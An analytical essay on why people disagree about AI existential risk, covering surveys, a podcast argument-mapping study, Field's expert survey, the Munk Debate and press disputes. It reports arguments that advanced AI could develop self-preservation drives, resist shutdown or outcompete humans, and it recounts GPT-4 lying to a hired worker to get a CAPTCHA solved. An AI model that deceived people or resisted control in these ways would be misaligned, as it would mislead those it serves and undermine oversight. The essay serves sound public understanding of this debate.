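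Critics have some excuse, because the title is much easier to remember than its qualifications, and Yudkowsky has also sounded close to hopeless about humanity's overall chances. In a 2022 post, he said it was obvious that humanity would not solve the alignment problem and suggested that people should aim to "die with dignity". He published it on April 1 and was coy about whether he was joking, but few readers took it as only a joke. "Certain of doom" is therefore a fair description of Yudkowsky's mood and of one conditional claim, but critics who apply it to Hinton or Bengio are making a weak man argument.

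A critic who shows that the book is overconfident has found a real fault but has not yet answered the book's call for a treaty. Many people would support such a treaty even if the chance of everyone dying were only 20%.

### The Harvard survey

Soares spoke about the book at Harvard on March 11, 2026, to about 180 people. He gave a 13-minute talk, Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience then asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of audience surveys taken before and after the event, with matched answers from 89 people who completed both.

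The median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change. People chose from seven ranges, and the paper reports the middle of each range, so the median could only move in jumps, in this case from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean rose by only six percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54 of the 89) didn't change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

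The people who knew least about the subject moved most. Those who had heard "a little" about it went up by 12 points on average, and none went down. None of the ten self-described experts went up, and two went down. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts benefited more from the counterarguments, but say that two people are weak evidence.

The gap between the 70% and the 5% median among AI researchers doesn't show that the public is far more worried. The respondents had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their median was already 50% before Soares spoke. The question also told them to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", so their estimates were conditional on there being no treaty of the kind Soares was there to recommend. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the poll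 was anonymous. Soares was also testing the effect of his own talk about his own book. The paper acknowledges most of these problems.

The survey is more useful as evidence of how certain worried people are. The audience was about as sympathetic as Soares could expect to find, had just heard his argument, and was asked about a future in which nobody intervenes. Even so, the typical answer was only between 60% and 80%.

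### Skeptics and zero

Worried people make the opposite mistake when they say skeptics think there is no risk at all. A few prominent people do say there is none, just as a few say catastrophe is certain. Jensen Huang spoke of "a 0% chance", though he was talking about the world ending by 2030, and Field describes LeCun's figure as "effectively zero".

Many other skeptics give a small but nonzero probability. In a 2022 forecasting study by Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues summarize, the median "superforecaster" (someone with an excellent record of predicting world events) gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert gave 3%. In a smaller study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the skeptics, who were also mainly superforecasters, gave a 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100.

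The difference between 0.38% and zero affects whether a safety program is worth funding. Spread evenly over the rest of the century, 0.38% is about one chance in 2,000 per decade. Shulman and Thornley calculated that a $10 billion program was worth its cost to Americans if it lowered the risk over a decade by about one in 65,000, which is only about a thirtieth of the risk a typical superforecaster estimates. A skeptic who accepts that estimate might still doubt that any program could achieve even this reduction, but would have to agree that there is some risk to reduce.

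Other skeptics decline to give a number. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can attach a meaningful probability to catastrophic misalignment, so it would be wrong to describe them as claiming that the probability is zero.

Field's survey of 111 AI experts suggests that many people fit neither caricature. Of his respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the experts agreed with both statements.

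## Where the two sides' reasoning parts

People who can't see why others disagree with them about AI risk often blame bad values or ignorance. They say that accelerationists don't care whether humanity survives, that worried people care only about the far future, or that skeptics haven't read the arguments. Researchers have tested explanations like these by analyzing podcast interviews and surveying AI experts. Both suggest that people disagree mainly about how AI will behave and what will happen. Values matter in a minority of cases, and ignorance is at most part of the explanation.

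### How to take an argument apart

Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, analyzed what guests said about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, where interviews usually last two or three hours. Their revised version of September 2026 covers nearly all of the first 493 episodes, from April 2018 to March 2026. They treat an opinion as a conclusion supported by a chain of premises, and they sort premises into five types:

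- Factual premises are about the present or the past. Eliezer Yudkowsky said that developers train AI systems on computers connected to the internet.
- Forecasts are about the future. Yann LeCun said that superintelligence will arrive gradually.
- Causal premises are about what leads to what. LeCun said that if some AI systems go rogue, people can use good ones against them.
- Evaluative premises are about what is good or bad. Marc Andreessen said that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof.
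- Definitional premises are about what a word covers. Andreessen said that claims nobody can test are religious speculation, not science.

Language models did most of the analysis. They first summarized what each guest had said about AI. DeepSeek and Claude then separately extracted conclusions and premises from each summary, including unstated premises that the argument needed. GPT-4.1 compared the two versions and made the final decision. The models also sorted the conclusions by topic and labeled each one optimistic, pessimistic or neutral.

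On existential risk, this produced 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. The models compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, except for 40 pairs in which both came from the same person. They found a contradiction in 7,526 of the remaining 9,182 pairs. In the other 18%, one person could hold both conclusions without contradicting themselves.

The models then looked for divergences, points where two chains make incompatible claims about the same thing. A divergence is a "root" if settling another divergence wouldn't resolve it. Suppose Carol favors a pause on AI and Dan opposes it. If they disagree only because Carol expects AI to escape human control and Dan doesn't, their differing forecasts are the root, since agreeing on a forecast would end the argument. If Dan would oppose a pause even if he shared Carol's forecast, because he thinks machines would be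 worthy successors to humanity, they also have a root disagreement about values.

### Mostly causes and forecasts

Some types of premise are more common than others, so Truong and colleagues compared each type's share of the divergences with its share of the premises. If 30% of two guests' premises are causal, and the guests are equally likely to diverge over any premise, about 30% of their divergences should be causal. The table gives the averages for existential risk, with 95% confidence intervals for the differences.

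| Type | Share of roots | Share of premises | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% | +11.5 (6.4 to 16.9) |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% | +15.0 (11.1 to 19.0) |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% | −19.6 (−23.5 to −15.6) |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% | −5.4 (−7.9 to −2.7) |
| Definitional | 4.0% | 5.5% | −1.5 (−3.9 to +1.5) |

About two thirds of the root disagreements are over causal claims or forecasts. Only one in nine is over values, and some of those aren't moral disagreements. Andreessen's demand for extraordinary proof, for example, is about standards of evidence.

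Guests clashed over values about as often as the baseline predicts. Values make up 16.1% of all divergences, almost exactly their share of the premises. Values are less common among the root divergences because many of these clashes, like Carol and Dan's argument about the pause, depend on a disagreement about something else.

The method can detect clashes of values when they exist. In the interviews about AI companions, values made up 29.6% of the roots. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a chatbot company, said that 80% of conversations with its chatbot made users feel better immediately. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not contradict her figure, but he still preferred human company.

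The average also hides a few guests who really do have unusual values. Four argued that AI could carry life or humanity's legacy beyond Earth even if biological humans die. Another thought extinction by AI would be less bad than extinction by a biological disaster, because the AI would probably go on to do something interesting. The models classified these arguments as optimistic. Such guests are rare, but someone who wants people to survive does disagree with them about values.

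The models also grouped the arguments by causal story. The most common pessimistic story, which 12 guests told, was that a very capable AI would pursue goals that leave no place for humans. Only four guests described a hostile uprising like the ones in *Terminator* or *Frankenstein*, so in these interviews the robot uprising is a weak man (a real but unrepresentative argument) and not quite a straw man.

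### LeCun and Yampolskiy

One pair is LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, whose p(doom) figures are about as far apart as possible. LeCun concluded that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated and manageable. He expects engineers to build a system as smart as a cat first and to add safeguards as they build smarter ones. He said that nobody discovered a general principle of turbojet safety in advance, and that jet engines became safe through decades of refinement.

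Yampolskiy concluded that controlling superintelligence is effectively impossible in the long run. He compared permanent safety to a perpetual motion machine, because the most complex software ever written would have to go a hundred years or more without a bug, even though it could modify itself. He said people can recover from an ordinary security failure but not from extinction.

The models found seven divergences between them, of which three were roots:

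1. Will AI improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up? (forecast)
2. Can good AI systems stop rogue ones before the damage is permanent? (causal)
3. People have usually found countermeasures to new technologies, but does that pattern apply to a disaster with no second chance? (factual)

The other four disagreements depend on the first. One of them is about whether turbojets or perpetual motion machines are the better analogy.

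The two men's chains of reasoning together contain 23 premises: 12 factual, 7 causal, 3 forecasts and 1 definition. Forecasts make up 13% of the premises and factual claims 52%, but each accounts for a third of the roots. The table shows the same pattern on a larger scale.

But the first root divergence is doubtful. LeCun said that superintelligence will arrive gradually, and Yampolskiy said that AI systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves. Both could be right, and the AI 2027 team's model includes both continuous progress and self-improvement. LeCun also said that "doomers" assume superintelligence will be a single event in which one machine suddenly takes over, but Yampolskiy doesn't assume this anywhere in his chain of reasoning. The clash of forecasts that the models recorded therefore seems to be partly a misreading by LeCun, and four other divergences depend on that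 clash.

The two men also seem to want different amounts of safety, a difference that none of the three roots covers. LeCun wants AI to be safe the way jet engines are, while Yampolskiy wants a guarantee because, in his view, an AI failure could kill everyone and a plane crash couldn't. How small a chance of extinction to accept is partly a question of values. Truong and colleagues write that both men treat extinction as unacceptable, but neither man's chain includes a value judgment as a premise, so the models had no values to compare.

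### How far to trust the podcast study

This problem goes beyond one pair. People seldom bother to say that extinction would be bad, and a guest who privately thinks otherwise has good reason to keep quiet. Truong and colleagues answer that their models filled in unstated premises, which made up 42.5% of all evaluative premises. That helps, but the models could only infer what a guest would need to believe for the argument to make sense, and a guest who is indifferent to extinction could make an argument that doesn't reveal it.

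The method also leaves out some disagreements about priorities, because the models were told not to count two conclusions as a disagreement if they differed only in emphasis. A present-harms critic may grant that AI could kill everyone someday and still think the money should go to fixing biased software now. Someone worried about extinction could agree that the software is biased and still want to spend the money differently. That would be a serious disagreement, partly about values, but a test for logical contradiction could easily miss it.

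The low share of factual roots doesn't show that the two sides agree on the facts, either, because a divergence requires both people to have addressed the same point. LeCun made several claims about bioweapons, for example, but Yampolskiy's chain has nothing about them.

Fridman's guests are not a random sample of any camp. They are people he chose to invite, and some, such as the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, are not AI experts. The comparisons also mix periods. A guest who said in 2019 that superintelligence was nowhere in sight counts as disagreeing with a guest from 2025, though the first may have changed his mind since. And 7,526 pairs sounds like more evidence than it is, because they all come from the same 193 conclusions. (The confidence intervals take this into account.)

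Using language models as judges adds further doubts. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted chains and accepted 196 without reservation, but they compared the chains with the models' summaries rather than with the interviews. They didn't check the later steps, where the models identified divergences and roots. In 72.5% of cases, DeepSeek and Claude both agreed with the final decision about whether a divergence was a root.

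The models may also lean toward the answer the study found. Truong and colleagues mention earlier work in which language models diagnosed the sources of conflicts nearly as well as people did, but blamed causal beliefs too often. People may do this too. *Decoding cultural conflicts* (Koçak, Puranam and Yegin, 2023) reports an experiment in which participants who were told only that two managers had different opinions about a proposal rated differences in causal beliefs as a more likely source of the dispute than differences in values (3.94 versus 3.50 on a five-point scale).

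*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models to one of the AI Impacts survey questions on AI risk. A model that gives a 10% chance of extinction can still sort premises correctly, as a person can, but having human judges repeat the later steps would be reassuring.

Despite these doubts, the main result is probably right about what people argue over in public. The gap between causal beliefs and values is large, and the same models found many more clashes of values in the debate about AI companions.

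Koçak and colleagues also asked participants to rate how likely the two managers were to reach agreement. Compared with when the managers agreed about everything, ratings were 0.58 points lower on the five-point scale when they disagreed only about whether the proposal would work, and 0.87 points lower when they disagreed only about the company's moral duty. Someone who wrongly thinks an opponent doesn't care about human survival may therefore give up on an argument that evidence could help settle.

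### Tools and agents

To find the sources of disagreement, Field had 111 AI experts rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). He defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The table gives the share of all respondents who agreed and the average rating in each group.

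| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Some AIs, now or in the future, may have welfare that matters morally | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
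| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

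Field found that some of these beliefs tend to go together. People who think future AIs will be tools are more likely to think that we can turn them off and that the risks are overstated, a view he calls AI as a "controllable tool". People who expect AIs to have drives toward self-preservation are more likely to think researchers should be concerned, a view he calls AI as an "uncontrollable agent". The first group also wants AGI sooner. Respondents who wanted it soon rated the statement about turning AIs off 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who never want anyone to build it.

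This fits the podcast study fairly well, because the beliefs that separate the clusters are mostly forecasts and causal claims. The one clearly moral statement, about AI welfare, had little correlation with the others. But the survey had no question about how bad extinction would be, so it is weak evidence that the experts share values.

The two clusters group beliefs, not people, and many experts don't fit either one. Field connected two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25. At that minimum, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Experts who think AI is a tool are somewhat more likely to think the risks are overstated, but it would be a mistake to assume that any one of them does.

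The sample is also small. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% responded. His percentages for each career imply that about eight respondents were safety researchers, and their averages in the table are consistent with seven answers. Most of these researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey, so their column describes a few colleagues more than the profession as a whole.

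### What the experts had heard of

Field writes in his abstract that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence. But in his detailed results, the 21% are those who said they knew the idea well or knew a fair amount about it. About 16% more knew a little, and the remaining 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. So at least 37% had heard of it, as had some of the 63%. It is fair to say that most of these experts didn't know the idea by name, but not that four in five had never come across it.

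Experts can also understand an idea without knowing its name. About half of the experts agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives toward self-preservation, though far fewer knew the term for the best-known argument for this view. Similarly, 43% had at most heard of "empirical risk minimization", which means choosing the model with the smallest average error on its training data. Most machine learning does roughly this, so many of these experts probably use the method at work without knowing its textbook name.

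The safety researchers knew some standard machine-learning ideas less well than their colleagues did, especially difficult ones such as Markov random fields, which represent dependencies among many uncertain quantities. Skeptics could use this to accuse them of ignorance in return, but it would be silly to conclude from about eight people and a few technical terms that people fear AI because they don't understand it. The claim that ignorance explains skepticism also needs better evidence.

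### Does ignorance make people skeptical?

Field found that people who knew less about AI safety were less worried, and he suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity. For instance, 41% of those who didn't know the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people) agreed that we can always just turn AIs off, compared with 15% of those who knew it.

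The safety researchers account for some of this gap, but not all of it. Their average of 1.29 is possible only if none of the seven agreed. If all seven were among the roughly 26 respondents who knew the term, about 21% of the other 19 agreed, which is still only half of 41%.

But people's views of the danger could determine how much they read about it, rather than the other way around. Someone who finds the danger implausible has little reason to read about it, while someone who finds it frightening may read a great deal and then make it a career. This would produce the same correlation even if reading never changed anyone's mind. The audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed at Harvard, for example, was far more worried than most AI researchers before the talk began.

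An experiment can separate the two explanations, and Field ran a small one. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings, then asked them to rate the nine statements again. The readings were Stuart Russell's summary of the case for worrying about AI, a well-known warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and, for comparison, a WIRED article about AI misuse that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction.

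If ignorance were the main cause of skepticism, the first three readings should have raised concern more than the WIRED article did. Respondents became slightly more worried on average, but neither this change nor the differences between the readings were statistically significant. They rated Russell's text the most convincing, but it didn't clearly change their minds more than the others did.

Field thinks this may show that people defend their worldviews or find it hard to update them. The experiment was also too small to detect a modest effect. 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. If the changes in people's ratings had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the average changes for two texts would have to differ by about half a point on the five-point scale to be statistically significant. The readings also took less than five minutes, which is too short to teach people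 much.

Some respondents' comments suggest that they understood the text and rejected it. One complained that the text extrapolated "naively from a graph", and pointed out that if Moore's law continued forever, transistors would become impossibly small. That may be a bad reason to dismiss the trend in AI, but it addresses the argument as written, and more reading about instrumental convergence wouldn't answer it.

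Other evidence also suggests that ignorance is not the main explanation. In the much larger AI Impacts survey, researchers who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median estimate as researchers overall. LeCun restated the coffee robot argument correctly and still rejected it. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed the literature's unstated assumptions in detail and still wanted attention to go elsewhere. In an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree, months of discussion failed to bring the two sides together. Informed skeptics may also be missing from surveys like Field's. Scientific American reported that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined a similar one because of its "AI-doomer" framing.

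Ignorance probably explains some cases. In the survey by the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, one researcher dismissed the idea of a rogue superintelligence "like in a HAL9000-like or SkyNet-like scenario", which suggests that films had shaped their idea of the risk. But we can't tell from most of the answers whether the person had heard the argument for AI risk. Only 3.4% of 3,718 researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry, and another 4.0% named alignment and control. A researcher who named misinformation might never have heard the argument, might have rejected it, or might take it seriously and still worry more about misinformation.

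A person in that last group could agree with a worried colleague about every probability. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, by a writer who is worried about AI, says that the field's inaction seems to come less from confidence that AGI will go well than from habits of mind. It gives the example of early COVID-19 coverage. A journalist who thought there was a 10% chance of a devastating pandemic should have said so in the headline, instead of warning readers about panic. By the same reasoning, another explanation of why a robot would resist being switched off may not help a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance and then ignores it. It would be more useful to ask that researcher what a 5% chance of everyone dying would justify doing.

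## Public debates and press disputes as records of misreading

Debaters have to answer their opponents on the spot, so the record of a debate shows what each speaker thinks the others believe. In the best-known debate on AI extinction risk, speakers on both sides answered positions that nobody on the stage held. The two skeptics agreed that the danger was negligible, but their reasons contradicted each other. In press disputes, a headline can also attribute more to someone than the article does.

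### The Munk Debate

On June 22, 2023, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark debated Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell in Toronto on whether "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Each speaker had six minutes to open and three for a rebuttal, followed by about 40 minutes of open discussion. The moderator, Griffiths, had interviewed all four beforehand for The Hub, a Canadian news site, and the transcripts of those interviews are the best record of what each believed. The fullest written account of the debate itself is Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*. It is a machine-generated summary that garbles names and often doesn't identify the speaker, so it is weaker evidence of who said what.

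LeCun told Griffiths that AI safety is "just another engineering problem". He compared it to making jet engines safe and expected engineers to build smarter systems step by step, as he did on Lex Fridman's podcast. He also had a design for a controllable AI, though nobody had built it. He said that if safety proved impossible, people would not build the machines, as they gave up on nuclear-powered cars in the 1950s.

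Mitchell said today's systems are tools that "don't want anything". She expected AI to spread disinformation, magnify biases and perhaps disrupt economies, but saw no evidence that it could replace people in every part of life in the near future. She thought modern societies have many layers of protection against sudden shocks. When asked for the most plausible argument on the other side, she chose the danger of people misusing AI, but doubted AI would give them a new way to destroy humanity.

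Tegmark described three routes to disaster. An AI could relentlessly pursue a goal that doesn't match ours, a malicious person could use an obedient AI to kill as many people as possible, or AI could outcompete people. In the third case, companies, armies and governments that leave decisions to AI would beat those that don't, until people had no control left. He added that he was not a "gloomer who thinks all is lost".

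Bengio worried most about people who would misuse very capable AI or give it badly chosen instructions. He also thought a machine could escape control, because survival is a useful sub-goal for almost any goal. He didn't think GPT-4 was dangerous by itself, and he didn't know when smarter machines would arrive.

The table compares these positions with ones that opponents answered.

| Debater | Position held | Position opponents answered |
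|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | AI could take control by several routes, some of them gradual | One day, a machine will suddenly become superintelligent and take over |
| Bengio | People could misuse AI or lose control of it, partly because survival is a useful sub-goal | Intelligent machines will want to dominate |
| LeCun | Human-level AI is coming, and engineers will make it safe | The risk is exactly zero |
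| Mitchell | Superhuman AI is too far off to worry about, and AI misuse would not end civilization | The risk is exactly zero |

LeCun rejected the idea of a sudden takeover in his interview and again on stage. He had some reason to raise it, since Tegmark had mentioned machines that improve themselves, but being outcompeted could take decades. When the discussion on stage turned to being outcompeted, one of the skeptics did answer Tegmark, saying that companies using AI wouldn't necessarily do better and that people had adapted to writing and calculators without losing their independence.

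LeCun missed Bengio's point when he argued about dominance. He repeated the claim from his 2019 article with Zador that the desire for power comes from human evolution, not from intelligence. But Griffiths had asked Bengio why an AI would want to hurt anyone, since it can't take offense at how someone looked at it across a bar, and Bengio had answered with instrumental convergence, which doesn't require a wish to dominate.

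Tegmark misread the skeptics in turn. "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent," he said, and LeCun answered that it was negligible, according to *Munk Debate on AI*, a post on the LessWrong forum. LeCun compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity. Since the asteroid risk isn't zero, Tegmark's reading of the motion would make it true even if LeCun were right about the risk from AI.

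In a much better restatement, someone, apparently Tegmark, compared the debaters to people on a ship. Bengio fears there is a waterfall ahead, Mitchell doubts that it exists, and a third person thinks they will find a solution when they get closer. The third view is roughly LeCun's, though he could have objected that he already had a solution in mind. Video Highlight doesn't record whether he or Mitchell accepted the comparison.

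Before the debate, Griffiths asked all four which opposing argument they found most credible. LeCun named the question of how to design AI for safety and immediately added, "I have a solution. So I'm not worried." Mitchell named misuse. Bengio and Tegmark didn't name one and talked instead about why they hoped to reduce the risk. Griffiths had mixed his question to them with suggestions about regulation, which may have distracted them from the question.

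### Two skeptics who disagreed

LeCun and Mitchell disagreed about whether human-level AI is near. According to von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), LeCun thought superintelligence was possible in the foreseeable future, though important elements were still missing, while Mitchell thought it was not.

Mitchell and LeCun could hardly both be right. Work on LeCun's design for safe AI was not urgent if Mitchell was right. But if LeCun was right, Mitchell lost her main reason for calling the danger speculative, and people's safety depended on a design that nobody had tested.

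They also saw different problems in the systems of 2023. LeCun said that language models were "intrinsically unsafe" if one believed that making them bigger would produce human-level intelligence. He didn't believe that, and he bet that language models would disappear within five years. The deadline is June 2028, and the leading AI systems of late 2026 still rely on them. Mitchell thought that a language model had no agency of its own, so it couldn't become a threat in that way.

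The contradiction between Mitchell and LeCun made them hard to answer as a team, though it doesn't show that their conclusion is false, since one of them may be right. Evidence that AI was advancing quickly counted against Mitchell but hardly affected LeCun's case. Arguing that LeCun's safeguards would fail didn't weaken the case of Mitchell, who saw no machine that needed them. Von Wendt, who is worried about AI, speculates that this mix of positions helped them with the audience, because LeCun seemed moderate next to Mitchell.

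### Five ways of talking past each other

After the debate, an AI safety researcher on the concerned side wrote that the debaters had talked past each other in five ways, and the record has an example of each.

The debaters disagreed about whether to count safety work when judging the risk from AI. Bengio told LeCun that proposing solutions to the safety problem "means that there is a problem that needs to be fixed". Suppose AI would have a 20% chance of ending civilization if nobody worked on safety, and a 0.1% chance if engineers did everything LeCun recommends. Both men could accept these figures, and LeCun could still call the risk negligible while Bengio called AI a threat. This confusion doesn't involve Mitchell, who didn't expect a dangerous machine.

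The debaters also argued about when superintelligent machines would arrive, though the motion didn't mention dates. Mitchell said that people had wrongly predicted such machines in the 1950s and 1960s, while Bengio expected them within a few years to a few decades. One speaker pointed out that they could take power from humanity even if they didn't arrive for 300 years. If Mitchell was right about the dates, people had good reason not to panic in 2023, but the motion could still be true.

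The researcher's third complaint was about arguments that persuade mostly by association. Mitchell compared fears about AI to unfounded speculation about vaccines. Bengio brought up fossil fuel companies that hid the damage they did. Someone on the skeptics' side recalled early fears of trains and jazz. These comparisons contain some argument, since companies hide risks and people panic about new technology. But they also signal to the audience which side sensible people are on, and both sides can find as many as they like.

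The fourth was a shift from arguing about the danger to arguing about policy. The skeptics said that no existential risk had been demonstrated that would require a pause in AI development, and Tegmark wanted companies to prove that powerful systems are safe before releasing them, as drug makers must. Someone can believe in the danger and oppose a pause, or doubt the danger and still want safety tests. *Munk Debate on AI* suggests that a motion about slowing down research would have been better because it would have made the speakers argue about policy openly.

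Finally, Mitchell said that attention is limited and that talk of extinction diverts it from disinformation and bias. Experiments such as Hoes and Gilardi's can test whether it does. As an argument against the motion, though, her point is circular, because a real threat to everyone's survival would deserve attention even if other problems received less.

### What spectators made of it

The podcaster Tim Scarfe and the writer David Foster, skeptics who watched the debate, had a different complaint. In their view, it failed mainly because the speakers discussed what is possible and gave too little evidence about what is probable. In MLST's *Munk Debate on AI Commentary*, they said that Tegmark never gave a credible mechanism for extinction and that LeCun was too vague about the limits of current systems. They strongly agreed with Mitchell that fears about AI need evidence.

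This criticism is partly fair. Tegmark's claim that a technology's "blast radius" grows with its power doesn't show how likely AI is to kill everyone. But Scarfe and Foster also concluded that nobody had made a credible case that "today's AI" is an existential threat, when nobody had tried to. The motion was about research and development, and Bengio had told Griffiths that current systems weren't dangerous by themselves. Scarfe and Foster also criticized Bengio for saying that machines would "necessarily" develop a desire for self-preservation. In his interview, he had called self-preservation a useful sub-goal, which is a weaker claim and doesn't involve desire.

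Von Wendt, on the other side of the debate, also made mistakes. He wrote that neither Mitchell nor LeCun seemed very familiar with ideas such as instrumental goals, although LeCun had debated them at length in 2019. He also misread an ally. The first version of his post gave Bengio's probability of existential catastrophe as 10% to 50%. A commenter, evidently Bengio, explained that the range was for the arrival of superhuman AI. The range came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop, most of whom had little or no experience with AI safety. Von Wendt thanked him and corrected the post.

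Under the same post, another commenter accused people worried about extinction of "catastrophically" misunderstanding Mitchell, and linked to what they said was a video of her explaining her views. Someone replied that the commenter had confused her with the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell. The commenter then checked the video and found that the speakers were Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru.

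A more skeptical reader wrote to von Wendt, "I'm as surprised by your summary as you were by the outcome." This reader thought LeCun and Mitchell had the best points and that Tegmark mostly appealed to authority. The debate still moved the reader slightly toward Bengio, because the reader already knew and agreed with everything the skeptics said.

### The vote

Before the speeches, 67% of the audience voted for the motion and 33% against, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so the organizers asked people to vote by email. The debate video gave the result as 61% to 39%, and the organizers later changed it to 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists a three-point swing and a win for the side that opposed the motion, since the winner is the side that gains support.

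Reports differ even on the size of the swing. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* says that the skeptics gained four points, but the published figures of 67% and 64% imply three. Rounding could explain the difference, since a fall in support from 67.4% to 63.6% would be 3.8 points.

Munk Debates (2023) also reported that "only 3 percent" of the audience changed their opinions, which the vote can't show. In an audience of 100 with 67 people for the motion, if 15 supporters and 12 opponents switched sides, support would fall to 64. The swing would be three points, but 27 people would have changed their minds.

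The swing doesn't even show that the skeptics argued better, because a majority has more supporters to lose. If one person in ten on each side had switched for no good reason, support would have fallen from 67% to 63.6%, which rounds to the 64% the organizers published.

No one outside the organization seems to know how many people replied to the email. With 1,000 replies from a random sample, the margin of error would be about three points, as large as the swing. And the sample wasn't random, because people who cared more about the result were probably more likely to reply.

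The opening vote is better evidence, at least of what that audience thought. Before the debate began, two thirds of the people who voted in the hall were willing to call AI an existential threat, but the vote didn't measure how likely they thought a catastrophe was. Someone who put the chance at one in a million should have voted yes by Tegmark's reading and no by LeCun's.

### Did anyone restate an opponent's view?

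Mitchell had earlier debated Stuart Russell on the Munk Debates podcast about whether trying to build "true AI" puts humanity's survival at risk. Munk Debates' *The quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks* describes Russell's side as fearing superintelligent machines that "don't come with an off switch", and Mitchell's as thinking that this fear overrates machines and underrates human thought.

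According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, the two used the word "intelligent" in different senses without noticing. Russell meant the ability to influence the future in pursuit of many possible goals, while Mitchell meant something that includes understanding what people want and being helpful. She argued that a machine that used all the energy in the universe to do a simple task would lack common sense, so it would be a mistake to call it superhuman.

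Both are reasonable ways to use the word. Russell and Mitchell could have dropped it and asked whether people might build a machine that is intelligent in Russell's sense but not in Mitchell's, and how dangerous that machine would be, but neither did. Mitchell made the same argument on the Toronto stage in 2023, calling it a fallacy to imagine a machine smarter than people in every respect but without common sense. The usual reply is that a machine could understand exactly what people want and still not pursue it. One of von Wendt's commenters thought Bengio and Tegmark had missed the chance to say so.

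People from the AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology camps have also debated each other, but *On different worldviews* reports that they didn't have enough time to discuss their cruxes properly. Its author leans toward the "normal technology" side and describes *AI 2027* as predicting human extinction within a few years. That happens in only one of the scenario's two endings. In the other, AI companies slow down and humanity survives.

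The clearest case of one side accepting the other's restatement is in the comments under von Wendt's post. A skeptical commenter, who puts the existential risk from AI at no more than 0.01%, accepted Bostrom's orthogonality thesis but argued that it means only that a clever machine with terrible goals is possible, which is very weak evidence that anyone will build one. Someone on the other side agreed that the thesis alone implies nothing about existential risk, but replied that it does refute the claim that a machine would be kind because it was clever. The skeptic agreed and said Mitchell and LeCun were wrong on this point.

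They still disagreed about the size of the risk, but they had settled what one argument can and can't prove. They had no time limit and no audience vote to win. LeCun's accurate restatement of the coffee robot argument in 2019 also came in a written exchange. Two examples aren't much evidence that writing works better than live debate, and plenty of written exchanges are bad, but a writer can at least reread the other person's argument before answering it.

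### Huang and Amodei in 2025

Readers can mistake a newspaper's description of someone's view for the view itself. Mitchell complained to Griffiths about a New York Times report that GPT-4 had hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, one of the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, and had lied to the worker. She had looked into it and found that GPT-4 couldn't access the web, and that a person had typed everything in and suggested hiring someone. Her correction matters for judging how independently GPT-4 acted, but GPT-4 did come up with the lie, an excuse about poor eyesight.

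Disputes about what someone believes are harder to settle, because that person can deny holding the view. In June 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Dario Amodei said. Huang said Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, so expensive that nobody else should, and so powerful that everyone would lose their jobs.

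Anthropic answered that Amodei had never claimed that only Anthropic could build safe and powerful AI, and that he wanted transparency rules for every developer, including his own company. On a podcast that summer, Amodei called the attribution an outrageous lie and said he wanted a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's safety practices. Nvidia didn't back down and accused its critics of lobbying for regulatory capture against open-source AI.

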